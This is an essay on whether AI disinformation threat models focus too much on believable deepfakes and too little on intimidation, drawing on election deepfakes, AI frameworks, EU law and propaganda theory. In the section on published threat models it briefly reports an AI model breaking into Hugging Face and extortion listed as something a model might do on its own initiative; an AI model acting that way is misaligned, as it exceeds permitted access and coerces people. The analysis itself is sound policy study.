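# Do AI disinformation threat models focus too much on undetectable fakes and too little on intimidation?

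## The dispute and its terms

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has made such material cheap to make, and much of the planning against its misuse focuses on fakes realistic enough that people believe them. But political scientists who study authoritarian governments describe how a ruler can gain from broadcasting a falsehood that hardly anyone believes, because the broadcast shows power, frightens opponents or makes followers prove their loyalty. The dispute is over whether the people who plan defences against AI disinformation have given believable fakes too much attention and intimidation too little.

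Two videos from October 2025, posted three days apart, illustrate the difference. On the Tuesday night before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account named "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI copy of a newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the left-wing independent who led the polls, had withdrawn. An AI Connolly confirmed it, and an AI correspondent added that Friday's vote had been cancelled. Facebook users viewed the clip almost 30,000 times in the nearly 12 hours before Meta, Facebook's owner, took it down, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Alan Smeaton, a computing professor quoted in the BBC's *'Disgraceful' deep-fake AI video condemned by presidential candidate*, pointed to "minuscule clues" that the video was fake, such as slightly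 over-pronounced lip movements.

That video could have changed the result only if many Connolly supporters saw it, believed it, missed three days of news to the contrary and stayed at home on Friday. Connolly had 38% support to her nearest rival's 20% in a poll the week before, and won with 63.4% of the vote, as The Irish Times' *Almost half who spoiled vote in presidential election did not like any candidates* (2026) records. So the fake did not change the winner, though it may have fooled some people. The survey in *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), from Ireland's Electoral Commission, included 387 non-voters, and a cancelled election was not among their five most common reasons for not voting. But they chose from a ready-made list, so the survey is a poor test of whether the video kept people at home.

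According to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025), President Donald Trump shared the other video on 18 October, the day nearly seven million people joined "No Kings" protests against him. The AI clip shows him wearing a crown, flying a jet marked "KING TRUMP" and dumping brown sludge on demonstrators. A White House account reposted it with laughing emojis, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid*.

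The jet video could do harm without anyone believing that the flight took place, but only if a protester drew a conclusion about the real world from it (say, that the president despises people like them and faces no consequences for showing it) and became less willing to march, or if Trump's allies felt obliged to defend it. Neither is certain. YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025) reports that after watching the clip, 70% of US adults disapproved of the post, 52% called it disturbing and 21% called it funny. But people can disapprove without being afraid, and their disapproval could as easily send them out to the next march. A fact-check could have undone much of the harm in Ireland, but it has nothing to correct in the jet video.

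### The vocabulary

*Synthetic media* are images, audio, video or text generated or substantially altered with AI. The term does not imply wrongdoing. In India's 2024 election, for example, campaign teams used AI to dub candidates' speeches into other languages with the candidates' permission, according to interviews in India reported in *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025).

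The term *deepfake* is narrower. It means synthetic media that show a real person or event falsely and that the maker wants people to take as genuine. The Connolly bulletin fits this definition, but common usage is much looser. Daepp and colleagues found researchers and journalists applying the word to sexual images made without consent, to any believable AI depiction, to any AI depiction of a person, and even to everything generative AI produces. A count of "deepfakes" may therefore mix frauds with jokes and authorised dubbing.

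A *visible fake* is synthetic media that is labelled as artificial or plainly looks artificial to most viewers. In the 2026 race for governor of New York, the Republican Bruce Blakeman's campaign released an AI ad in which the Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to give children money. Few adults are likely to have mistaken it for real footage. Other cases are harder to classify. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican AI ad for lacking a "materially deceptive" label, while the candidate called the ad satire. A labelled ad can also look real. A group named Front Line Action ran an ad in Michigan with a fabricated family photograph of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The ad carried a written and a spoken notice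 that AI had helped to make it, according to Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. The notice makes the ad a visible fake, but it might still have convinced a viewer who missed the notice.

A *threat model* describes who might misuse a technology, how, against whom and with what harm. Defenders use it to choose their defences. A threat model for the Irish case might name an anonymous account as the attacker, a counterfeit news bulletin as the method, Connolly's voters as the target and lost votes as the harm. Detection software and fast removal are natural defences against that threat. This threat model is *deception-centred*, because the harm happens only if the audience believes the false content. If the harm were instead a frightened candidate, it would be much less obvious how detection software would help.

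The remaining terms come mostly from the study of propaganda. *Hard propaganda* is official messaging so crude, heavy-handed or preposterous that most of its audience sees through it. *Soft propaganda* is subtler and aims to be believed or enjoyed. The political scientist Haifeng Huang gives Chinese examples of both. His hard example is a poem idolising General Secretary Xi Jinping, written by an editor at the state news agency after Xi toured state media in February 2016. His soft examples are a credible-looking news item and an engaging work of art. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang adds that heavy-handedness depends on context and audience, so no single dividing line fits all countries. Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, in *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, describe the main goal of hard propaganda as domination, with persuasion secondary at most. In *Against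 Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda* (2023), the philosopher Megan Hyska treats hard propaganda as a counterexample to the view that propaganda always exploits irrationality. Someone who stays home because the state looks strong may be reading the situation correctly.

*Signalling* means revealing a hidden quality through an act that would be too difficult or damaging for those who lack it. Many Chinese citizens dislike and ridicule *Xinwen Lianbo*, the state's flagship television news, yet the government broadcasts it nationwide every evening at seven. Huang argues that only a government with great resources and organisation could impose so unpersuasive a programme. The idea needs adapting for AI, because a visible fake costs almost nothing to make. If such a fake signals strength, it must do so in another way, perhaps by causing a scandal that a weaker leader could not survive.

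*Common knowledge* is something everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. A viewer of *Xinwen Lianbo* may privately think the government is strong. Because the programme is everywhere and nobody openly objects, the viewer can also infer that the neighbours think so too and will probably stay at home if anyone calls a protest.

A *loyalty test* is a demand to endorse or repeat something false or absurd, so that compliance shows allegiance. During his 2016 tour, Xi demanded that the media be loyal to the Party. China Central Television greeted him with a slogan that gave its surname as "Party", declared itself "absolutely loyal" and invited inspection. Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon, publicly challenged the demand, and soon afterwards lost his microblogging account while state media attacked him by name. The slogan gave no useful information about television, but it showed who was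 willing to repeat it. Such tests are aimed at officials as much as the public. *Twisted tongue*, a 2025 paper on the limits of Chinese propaganda, notes that scholars see personality cults as a means of dominating junior officials too.

*Coercive use* is the use of synthetic media to frighten, humiliate or silence a person or group, whether or not anyone is deceived. Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist who campaigns against violent sexual video games, received hundreds of harassing posts in 2025, including AI images of her death. *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a New York Times article republished by Malaysia's The Star, gives her account.

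### Realism and coercion are different things

In some of the images, Roper was wearing a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier. That accurate detail made them, in her words, "a different kind of violation". The images were realistic, but nobody meant them to deceive her, since she knew she was alive. So "realistic or visible" describes how content looks to its audience, and "deceptive or coercive" describes how it does harm. Writers on AI disinformation tend to conflate these two distinctions because the cases that come to mind first, like the Irish bulletin, are both realistic and deceptive.

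An obvious fake can also spread a false claim. In September 2025 Trump posted a video set to mariachi music in which Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, wears a sombrero and a handlebar moustache. A viewer could laugh at the costume and still absorb the clip's false claim that Democrats had shut down the government to give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) also describes a visibly fake post from earlier that month that carried a threat. It spoofed the film *Apocalypse Now* under the title "Chipocalypse Now", and its caption warned that Chicago was "about to find out why it's called the Department of WAR".

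| | Harm through false belief | Harm through fear or humiliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | The counterfeit RTÉ bulletin in which Connolly quits the race | Images of Roper's death, in a dress she owns |
| **Visible** | The sombrero video, with its false claim about healthcare | "Chipocalypse Now", with its warning to Chicago |

An item can belong in both columns, as when a deception causes fear. For example, a caller used simulated gunfire to convince a high school in Washington state that a shooter was in its car park, and the school locked down for 20 minutes. The jet video clearly belongs in the bottom row, but its column, if it has one, depends on how it affected viewers.

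Threats that use obviously fake video also predate the current AI tools. In 2023 someone sent Jennifer Johnson, a judge in Florida, an animated video of her murder, probably made with a video game's character editor rather than AI. The 19th (2025), a US news organisation, reports that Johnson later told a forum the sender had named her and talked about her children, home and workplace. Because these personal details were true, more realistic graphics would probably have added little to the threat, even though the animation was obviously fake.

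### Three claims inside the question

People who say threat models give believable fakes too much weight are making at least three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

Critics first claim that *threat models centre on content that passes as real*. Readers can check this against AI companies' policies, government risk assessments and academic taxonomies. The claim is stronger if most of these documents define the harm as a misled audience, and weaker if they list harassment and intimidation separately, with defences to match. Daepp and colleagues offer some evidence for it. Fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan and India expected AI to be used mainly for deception, and the word "deepfake" did much to shape that expectation. They trained the public to spot fakes, set up units to analyse them and built or bought detection tools. This shows what defenders in two countries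 prioritised, but published threat models may differ. Even if those models do centre on believable fakes, the emphasis is justified if such fakes do most of the damage.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that *visible or coercive uses are common enough, or harmful enough, to deserve more weight*. Frequency and harm need separate evidence. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US campaign advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections up to 11 October, backed by $137 million. That total does not separate realistic ads from cartoonish ones, and a visibly fake ad, such as one about a Tooth Fairy short of cash, need not be intimidating. Even a count of only visible fakes would not show whether they did any harm.

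The best evidence of harm would be either an experiment in which people who know that a message is fake or absurd become less willing to protest, speak or stand for office, or a body of testimony from targets who withdrew from public life. Results showing no effect or the opposite effect would count against the claim. Lutscher and colleagues tested strongman propaganda in general and found that it made government opponents less willing to protest in Venezuela and, in calm times, in Türkiye, but more willing in the United States.

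A visible fake can do harm without intimidating anyone. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that viewers who recognise an ad as synthetic may still come away with bad feelings about the politician in it. Such an ad works as a smear, while the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. This evidence helps critics of deception-centred threat models argue against putting deception first, but it does little to show that intimidation should replace it.

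The last claim, about remedies, is that *detection and labelling do little against visible and coercive uses*. Detection means using software or trained people to work out whether AI made something. A label tells viewers that it did, and *provenance*, a record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was changed, can support both. The claim looks easy to defend for visible fakes, since the Front Line Action ad already carried its own label. Most of the relevant state laws nonetheless rely on disclosure. By Solender's count, four US states prohibit certain AI deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require some form of disclosure, though many states are more lenient with plain satire. The claim would hold if a labelled fake frightened or smeared people as much as an unlabelled one in a controlled test. If the label removed most of the effect, the claim would fail, at least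 for that kind of content.

It is less clear whether detection would help against realistic threats. Reliable detection of the simulated gunfire might have prevented the lockdown at the Washington school. It would have done little for Roper, who already knew that the images were fake. X, where most of the abuse appeared, repeatedly told her that posts showing her violent death did not break its rules. When she published some examples herself, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore.

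## What published AI threat models treat as the danger

The main AI threat models are public. OpenAI and Google publish frameworks for the most severe risks from their AI models. The European Union has a code of practice for the same class of models and a law on deepfakes, and an international group of experts assesses AI risks for governments. These documents give believable fakes less attention than critics suggest. Most describe the danger as AI that changes people's minds, often through conversation. Harassment and sexual images usually come under other headings, if they appear at all.

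### From deception to persuasion

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Sison, Daza and colleagues argued in *ChatGPT: More than a "Weapon of Mass Deception"* (2023) that the chatbot's main danger was its possible use for mass deception and for crimes that rely on deceit. The technical remedies they proposed included watermarks, detectors and fact-checkers.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. It tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The highest persuasion level was reserved for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model would not need fake footage or even false statements, so the threat model was not strictly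 centred on deception, but the harm still depended on changing people's minds.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it closely tracks when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company now closely tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it fails.

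Severity is the most likely reason for the exclusion. The fake RTÉ bulletin and the images depicting Caitlin Roper's death both fall far short of that threshold. Visible threats might also fail the newness test, since the animated threat to the Florida judge probably did not need AI. The revision left out both deception and intimidation, so it did not favour deception.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of subjects for further research. Shyam Krishna of the think tank RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

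OpenAI's explanation supports Krishna's reading. The company bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations, but it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its examples were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets provenance standards, and its support for provenance bills in Florida and California. So although OpenAI had defined the risk as persuasion, it highlighted a remedy for deception. A public policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) also puts deepfakes and provenance under "AI resilience", alongside education and jobs, rather than under "Safety".

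Persuasion has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. The framework defines this risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm, which can be a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

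Read literally, the definition could cover intimidation, since a government that scares people away from a protest has distorted their behaviour. But all the examples concern influence on opinion or elections. OpenAI also develops the category less than hacking, with no tiers of danger where hacking has three. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

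OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The reasons were the hacking ability of its Astra model and a break-in by another of its models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither reason concerned persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still judging Astra by the Preparedness Framework two weeks later.

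### Belief change as the yardstick

While OpenAI was dropping persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the danger level when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with it, and severe harm could reasonably result. The attacker is anyone who misuses a released or stolen model.

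The phrase "interactions with the model" in Google's danger level describes someone who talks to a chatbot, such as a voter whom it gradually persuades to believe a conspiracy theory. Someone who watches a video on social media has not interacted with the model that made it. On a plain reading, the danger level therefore excludes both the fake RTÉ bulletin and the "KING TRUMP" jet video, and anyone who accuses Google of fixating on undetectable fakes has misread its framework.

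Google DeepMind (2026) describes a test that follows the same idea. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to AI steering or a baseline without AI, then measure their attitudes again and check what they do. Measuring attitudes alone would miss a person who still dislikes the government but is now too frightened to show it. Checking behaviour could detect this effect if researchers used the design to test threats.

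Expert advice to governments has a similar focus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Its section on influence defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Intimidation, by contrast, works only if the target understands the threat.

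Most of the experiments behind that section measure how far people agree with a statement before and after they read AI text or talk to a chatbot. One of them, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), shows how the research on persuasion grew out of worries about deception. It compared AI-written articles with real propaganda from covert campaigns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI articles raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points and the human propaganda by 23. The comparison is fair for propaganda that hides its source, but it doesn't test whether propaganda that everyone recognises makes people afraid to speak.

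The report also does not treat mass deception as an established fact. It notes that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated, and that AI companies investigating influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the material. It also describes how researchers have turned since January 2025 from misleading content broadcast at scale towards subtler manipulation, such as flattery by chatbots and emotional exploitation. This shift moves the focus away from undetectable fakes, but not towards intimidation.

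The EU's code of practice comes nearest to naming a wider danger. Companies can follow it voluntarily to meet their legal duties for the most advanced models. Those that do must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe that risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. They list deception, persuasion and personalised targeting as methods, but not threats, and they draw particular attention to people who are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it.

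| Document | Who misuses the AI | Who is harmed | When the harm occurs | Must someone be fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No threat model for persuasion since 2025 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | People running influence campaigns | The public and democratic processes | When behaviour is distorted | Not by definition, though the examples concern opinion and elections |
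| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Anyone misusing a released or stolen model | People who interact with the model, and others affected by what they then do | When beliefs and behaviour change | No, but beliefs must change |
| EU code of practice | Anyone whom the model helps | Large populations or powerful decision-makers | When behaviour or beliefs are distorted | No, but the emphasis is on influence that people cannot detect |
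| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on influence | Political actors and scammers, among others | People whose choices the content changes, and public trust | When someone is influenced without full awareness | Usually, at least about what is being done to them |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on criminal content | Fraudsters, blackmailers and abusers | The person shown, or the person who pays | When money changes hands, or when someone makes, releases or threatens to release the content | Yes for fraud, no for abuse |

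This comparison supports only part of the critics' charge. Few of the documents treat a fake video as harmful only if viewers believe it is real. But nearly everything they say about political influence assumes that someone's mind changes, usually without that person noticing how. A government that frightens people with an obvious fake would fit the wording of two documents, OpenAI's newer framework and the EU code, but neither gives an example like it.

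### The EU's legal definition of a "deep fake"

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts content as a "deep fake" only if it would pass as real. Article 3 defines the term as an image, audio clip or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The RTÉ bulletin meets the definition because it is a video of a real politician and a real newsreader that a viewer could take for genuine news. The jet video shows a real president, but it doesn't meet the definition because hardly anyone would believe that the flight took place. "Chipocalypse Now" is excluded for the same reason. An AI-written death threat is also excluded, however convincing it is, because the definition does not cover text.

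The images of Roper's death are harder to classify. A stranger might have mistaken one for a photograph, but Roper could not have. The Act refers only to "a person", so the images probably count if that means any viewer, but do not count if it means the person they target. Even if they count, the Act requires only a label.

The word "truthful" might extend the definition slightly, to cover an obvious fake that carries a false claim, such as the sombrero video. Courts would have to decide whether such a video would "falsely appear" to be truthful. The European Advertising Standards Alliance, an industry body, has already complained that the European Commission's guidelines extend the definition beyond the Act's wording, according to Net Influencer, a trade publication.

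Article 50 of the Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic text, sound, images and video in a form that software can read, whether or not the output could fool anyone. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must disclose that a deep fake is artificial. A lighter disclosure is enough if the deep fake is part of an evidently satirical or creative work.

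So an obvious fake could carry an invisible mark from the provider while its publisher has no duty to tell viewers anything. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep viewers from mistaking fakes for real. The disclosure duty also doesn't cover many harassers, because it applies to deployers, and the Act does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as one. A man acting alone who sends a deep fake to a woman he hates generally does not have to disclose that it is artificial, though a political party that publishes one does.

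These transparency rules only took effect on 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) emphasises. EU lawmakers had just postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the transparency rules largely unchanged, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. They did give providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. It is therefore too early to judge how well the labels work in practice.

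### Where harassment and intimate images appear

These documents do cover intimidation and sexual abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses them at length, in a section on AI-generated content and criminal activity that is separate from its section on influence. Its list of harms to individuals includes defamation, psychological abuse, fraud and blackmail. The entry on defamation covers fake compromising material meant to force people out of public-facing work such as politics or journalism, which is a coercive use of synthetic media with a political effect.

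The same section cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% reported that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. The paper also concedes the critics' central point about remedies, that detection alone cannot address every risk, because harm can occur even when people clearly identify content as synthetic. Its example is child sexual abuse material.

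The EU documents make a similar division. An appendix to the code of practice lists intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material among further risks that companies should consider, beyond the four they must always assess. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, a rule separate from its labelling requirements (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

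The ban depends on consent, so it applies even if every viewer knows that the image is fake. At least on paper, EU law punishes this non-deceptive harm more heavily than missing machine-readable marks. Fines for breaking the ban go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for missing marks. The ban covers only realistic material, so a crude sexual cartoon of a politician probably falls outside it.

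The company frameworks have less on intimidation. OpenAI mentions extortion in its newer framework, but under loss of control, as something a model might do on its own initiative. Google's framework has no category for harassment. Both companies say these documents cover only part of their safety work. OpenAI says its other safeguards address many harms below the framework's threshold, and Google refers to a wider set of responsibility practices.

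A defender of the documents therefore has a fairly strong answer to the charge of neglect. A framework for disasters that kill thousands need not cover a campaign of abuse against one activist. The International AI Safety Report does discuss such abuse, and the EU has banned one of its worst forms. There are also practical reasons to treat it separately from disinformation. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake needs the image removed, its maker punished and the tool shut down, while fact-checkers would mostly draw more attention to the image by announcing that it is fake. On this view, critics missed the discussion of intimidation because they looked for it in the chapter on disinformation.

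This answer largely succeeds for the abuse of identifiable people, where the remaining criticism is that the threat models put it in the wrong category, not that they neglect it. It works much less well for intimidation aimed at a crowd. "Chipocalypse Now" threatened a whole city, so it does not fit a section on crimes against individuals. The threat was open, so it does not fit a definition of manipulation as influence that people do not fully understand. The attackers these documents mostly describe are criminals, fraudsters and covert foreign agents, and a US president who posts such a threat need not be any of these.

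Misfiling can also lead analysts to overlook threats to elections. Suppose a candidate leaves a race after someone circulates sexual deepfakes of her. Under the International AI Safety Report's categories, this would count as an injury to the candidate, through defamation or abuse. But her supporters have also lost the chance to vote for her, as Catherine Connolly's would have if enough of them had believed the RTÉ bulletin. An analyst who looked for threats to elections only in the section on influence would count the bulletin and miss the deepfakes.

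## Theories of why governments publish lies that nobody believes

When a government publishes a lie that nobody believes, it spends money and makes itself ridiculous without changing its citizens' opinions on the subject. Most theories of why governments do this hold that the audience learns about something other than the lie's content. People who know that President Trump never dropped sludge on protesters from a jet might still learn how much he can get away with, how few of their neighbours object, or which officials will defend him. The theories disagree about who learns what, and therefore about whether a cheap AI fake can have the same effect as an expensive personality cult.

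### Obedience without belief

While Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria, from 1970 to 2000, newspapers and television praised him as the "father", the "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen writes in *Ambiguities of Domination* that neither most Syrians nor the people who wrote these phrases believed them. She spent about two and a half years in Syria and interviewed more than 100 people, from senior officials to dissidents.

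Wedeen's article *Acting “As If”* (1998) opens with a story about a high-ranking officer who visited a regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams from the night before. One said he had seen the leader's face in the sky and climbed a ladder of fire to kiss it. Another said he had watched the leader crush the sun and then light the world with his own face. A soldier whom Wedeen calls M said he had seen his mother working as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. M was beaten and discharged. Wedeen heard the story from a close friend of M, so some details may be embellished. The officer cannot have thought the dreams were real, but he found out who would play along, and every soldier heard the others do it.

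*Ambiguities after Asad* (Wedeen 2000) argues that Assad's personality cult in Syria produced obedience without belief by getting citizens to act "as if" they revered him. The cult taught people which phrases would keep them out of trouble. It also made them accomplices, because a shopkeeper who put Assad's picture in the window was helping to spread the cult. And it isolated them, since a person who sees everyone else obey can feel alone in not believing. The more absurd the performance, the more clearly it showed that the government "could make most people obey most of the time".

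Syrians overcame some of this isolation by laughing together at jokes about the cult, which showed each of them that the others did not believe in it either. But Wedeen doubts that laughter did much to free them, because it also reminded them that they all obeyed anyway. Mocking an official AI video online can likewise show people that others disbelieve it without making them any less obedient.

Wedeen's evidence cannot separate the effect of Assad's cult from the effect of the violence that preceded it. The cult spread from the ruling party into ordinary life only after the government had crushed the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982 and Assad's brother Rifaat had tried to seize power in 1984. Imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s, and Wedeen argues that the cult had largely replaced them as a means of control. But Syrians who remembered Hama might have kept quiet without the cult.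 If so, the cult reminded people of a threat that the army had already made credible, and a government that had not used such violence would gain less from a similar cult.

In *Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel describes a similar arrangement in Communist Czechoslovakia. He imagines a greengrocer who puts a slogan sent by head office, "Workers of the world, unite!", in his shop window. The greengrocer has no interest in uniting the workers, and his customers do not read the sign. But slogans hang all over town, and people are well aware of the display as a whole, from which they learn what everyone else is doing and what they had better do too. A woman who ignores the greengrocer's sign may have just hung one in the corridor of her own office, and each of them makes it harder for the other to refuse.

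Havel and Wedeen disagree about whether absurdity strengthens an official lie. Havel thinks a lie needs a respectable surface, so that people can hide their fear from themselves. His greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient, though it would be true. He can display the official slogan because he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. Wedeen's Syrian evidence suggests that a preposterous demand shows more power than a respectable one. An official who has to defend the jet video has very little to hide behind, except perhaps the claim that it was only a joke.

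Havel also explains why such a system punishes trivial disobedience. If the greengrocer stops displaying the slogans and starts saying what he thinks, his superiors will move him to the warehouse, cut his pay and put his children's education at risk. Most of the people who punish him will not believe in the slogan either. They do it because others expect it and because leniency might make them suspects. Havel thinks the system has good reason to punish him, since the lie works only while everyone takes part, and one open refusal shows everyone that refusing is possible.

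In Syria and Czechoslovakia, citizens had to do something, such as recount a dream or hang a sign. Someone who scrolls past an official AI video has done nothing, and no neighbour has watched them comply. These cases are therefore relevant to visible fakes mainly where a government can push people to share or applaud them.

### Propaganda as a costly signal

Haifeng Huang's theory asks less of citizens, who only have to notice the message. In a 2015 article, Huang treated propaganda as a signal of strength, an argument that runs in four steps:

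1. A government spends heavily on a message that it has little hope of making people believe. China's government does this with *Xinwen Lianbo* and with compulsory political courses for students.
2. Citizens reason that a weak government could not have managed this. They conclude that theirs is strong, whatever they think of the message.
3. The message also reminds citizens that other people know the government is strong.
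4. A protest needs a crowd, and the government punishes people who join one that fails. Citizens who expect a strong government and cautious neighbours stay at home, even if the propaganda has made them like the government less.

The third step falls short of full common knowledge, but it is enough for a person deciding whether to march, who mostly needs to guess whether other people will turn up. Huang's own survey of Chinese students fits the theory. According to UC Merced's *Study*, compulsory political courses generally left the students unpersuaded but aware of the government's capacity for control.

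The idea that a message can work even if nobody takes in its content is older than Huang's article. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about the article with the same title, takes an example from the French historian Paul Veyne. Trajan's Column in Rome carries 184 carved scenes of the emperor's conquest of Dacia, spiralling up a 30-metre shaft. From the ground, nobody can make out the scenes beyond the first two turns. Veyne thought the column glorified Trajan through its size and excess, much as loudspeakers in an authoritarian country matter more for being everywhere than for what they broadcast.

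Huang's argument requires citizens to be unsure how strong their government is. If they already know, they learn nothing new from an expensive and ridiculous broadcast, though it might still remind them of it, as the posters did in Syria. Huang also suggests that some propaganda may be crude simply because lower-level bureaucrats are used to clumsy methods and find crude messages easier to produce than persuasive ones. Havel similarly describes a town that officials have plastered with slogans nobody reads, which are partly a message from the district secretary to the regional secretary. In that case an official is trying to please a superior, and any effect on the public is a by-product.

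### When AI makes the message cheap

Huang's argument depends on preposterous messages costing weak governments more than strong ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that being thought strong is worth 10 to any government, because it keeps protesters at home. A preposterous message costs a strong government 4 but a weak one 15, because a weak government has to bribe or bully reluctant broadcasters. The strong government gains 6 by sending the message, while the weak one would lose 5 and so keeps quiet. Anyone who sees the message can conclude that the government is strong, because only a strong government gains by sending it.

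If AI cuts both costs by 80%, to 0.8 and 3, sending the message becomes worthwhile for both governments, so it no longer distinguishes them. The last row of the table adds a cost that AI does not reduce, such as forcing every channel to carry the message or every official to repeat it. This cost is 3 for the strong government and 12 for the weak one.

| | Cost if strong | Cost if weak | Gain if strong | Gain if weak | Who sends it |
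|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 15 | 6 | −5 | Only the strong |
| AI cuts costs by 80% | 0.8 | 3 | 9.2 | 7 | Both |
| AI, plus compulsion | 3.8 | 15 | 6.2 | −5 | Only the strong |

The gains in the middle row depend on citizens treating the message as proof of strength, so they cannot last once both kinds of government send it. Citizens are then left with whatever they believed before. Suppose they think a strong government and a weak one equally likely, and that this reputation is worth 5. The strong government then gains 4.2 and the weak one 2. Both keep spending on a message that no longer gives citizens any information, because citizens would take silence as a sign of weakness.

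A strong government could respond by sending more messages. Four would cost it 3.2 but would cost a weak government 12, more than a reputation for strength is worth, so the number of messages would again distinguish the two. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model where weaker workers buy AI output and submit it as their own, which forces the ablest workers to produce more than they did before AI. But as the price of AI output falls towards zero, standing out is no longer worthwhile and effort collapses.

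*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can also offer a "hard signal", meaning evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. If employers can observe enough of this evidence, able applicants can set themselves apart again. Somewhat more of it may not be enough, because some weaker applicants may still pass for able ones. For a government, compulsory broadcasting is the equivalent of the work trial, and a small amount may likewise not be enough. A government that forces a few friendly channels to carry a message shows less power than one that forces every channel to carry it.

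Language models have already made written applications a weaker signal of worker quality in at least one market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

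The comparison with freelancers fails in one important way. An employer cannot easily tell whether AI wrote a proposal, but the audience of a visible fake knows that AI made it, and probably knows that it took a few minutes. A visible fake is therefore a poor way to show off resources from the start. It does not even distinguish governments from private citizens, since small organisations and individuals can now run propaganda operations on ordinary computers, as *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues.

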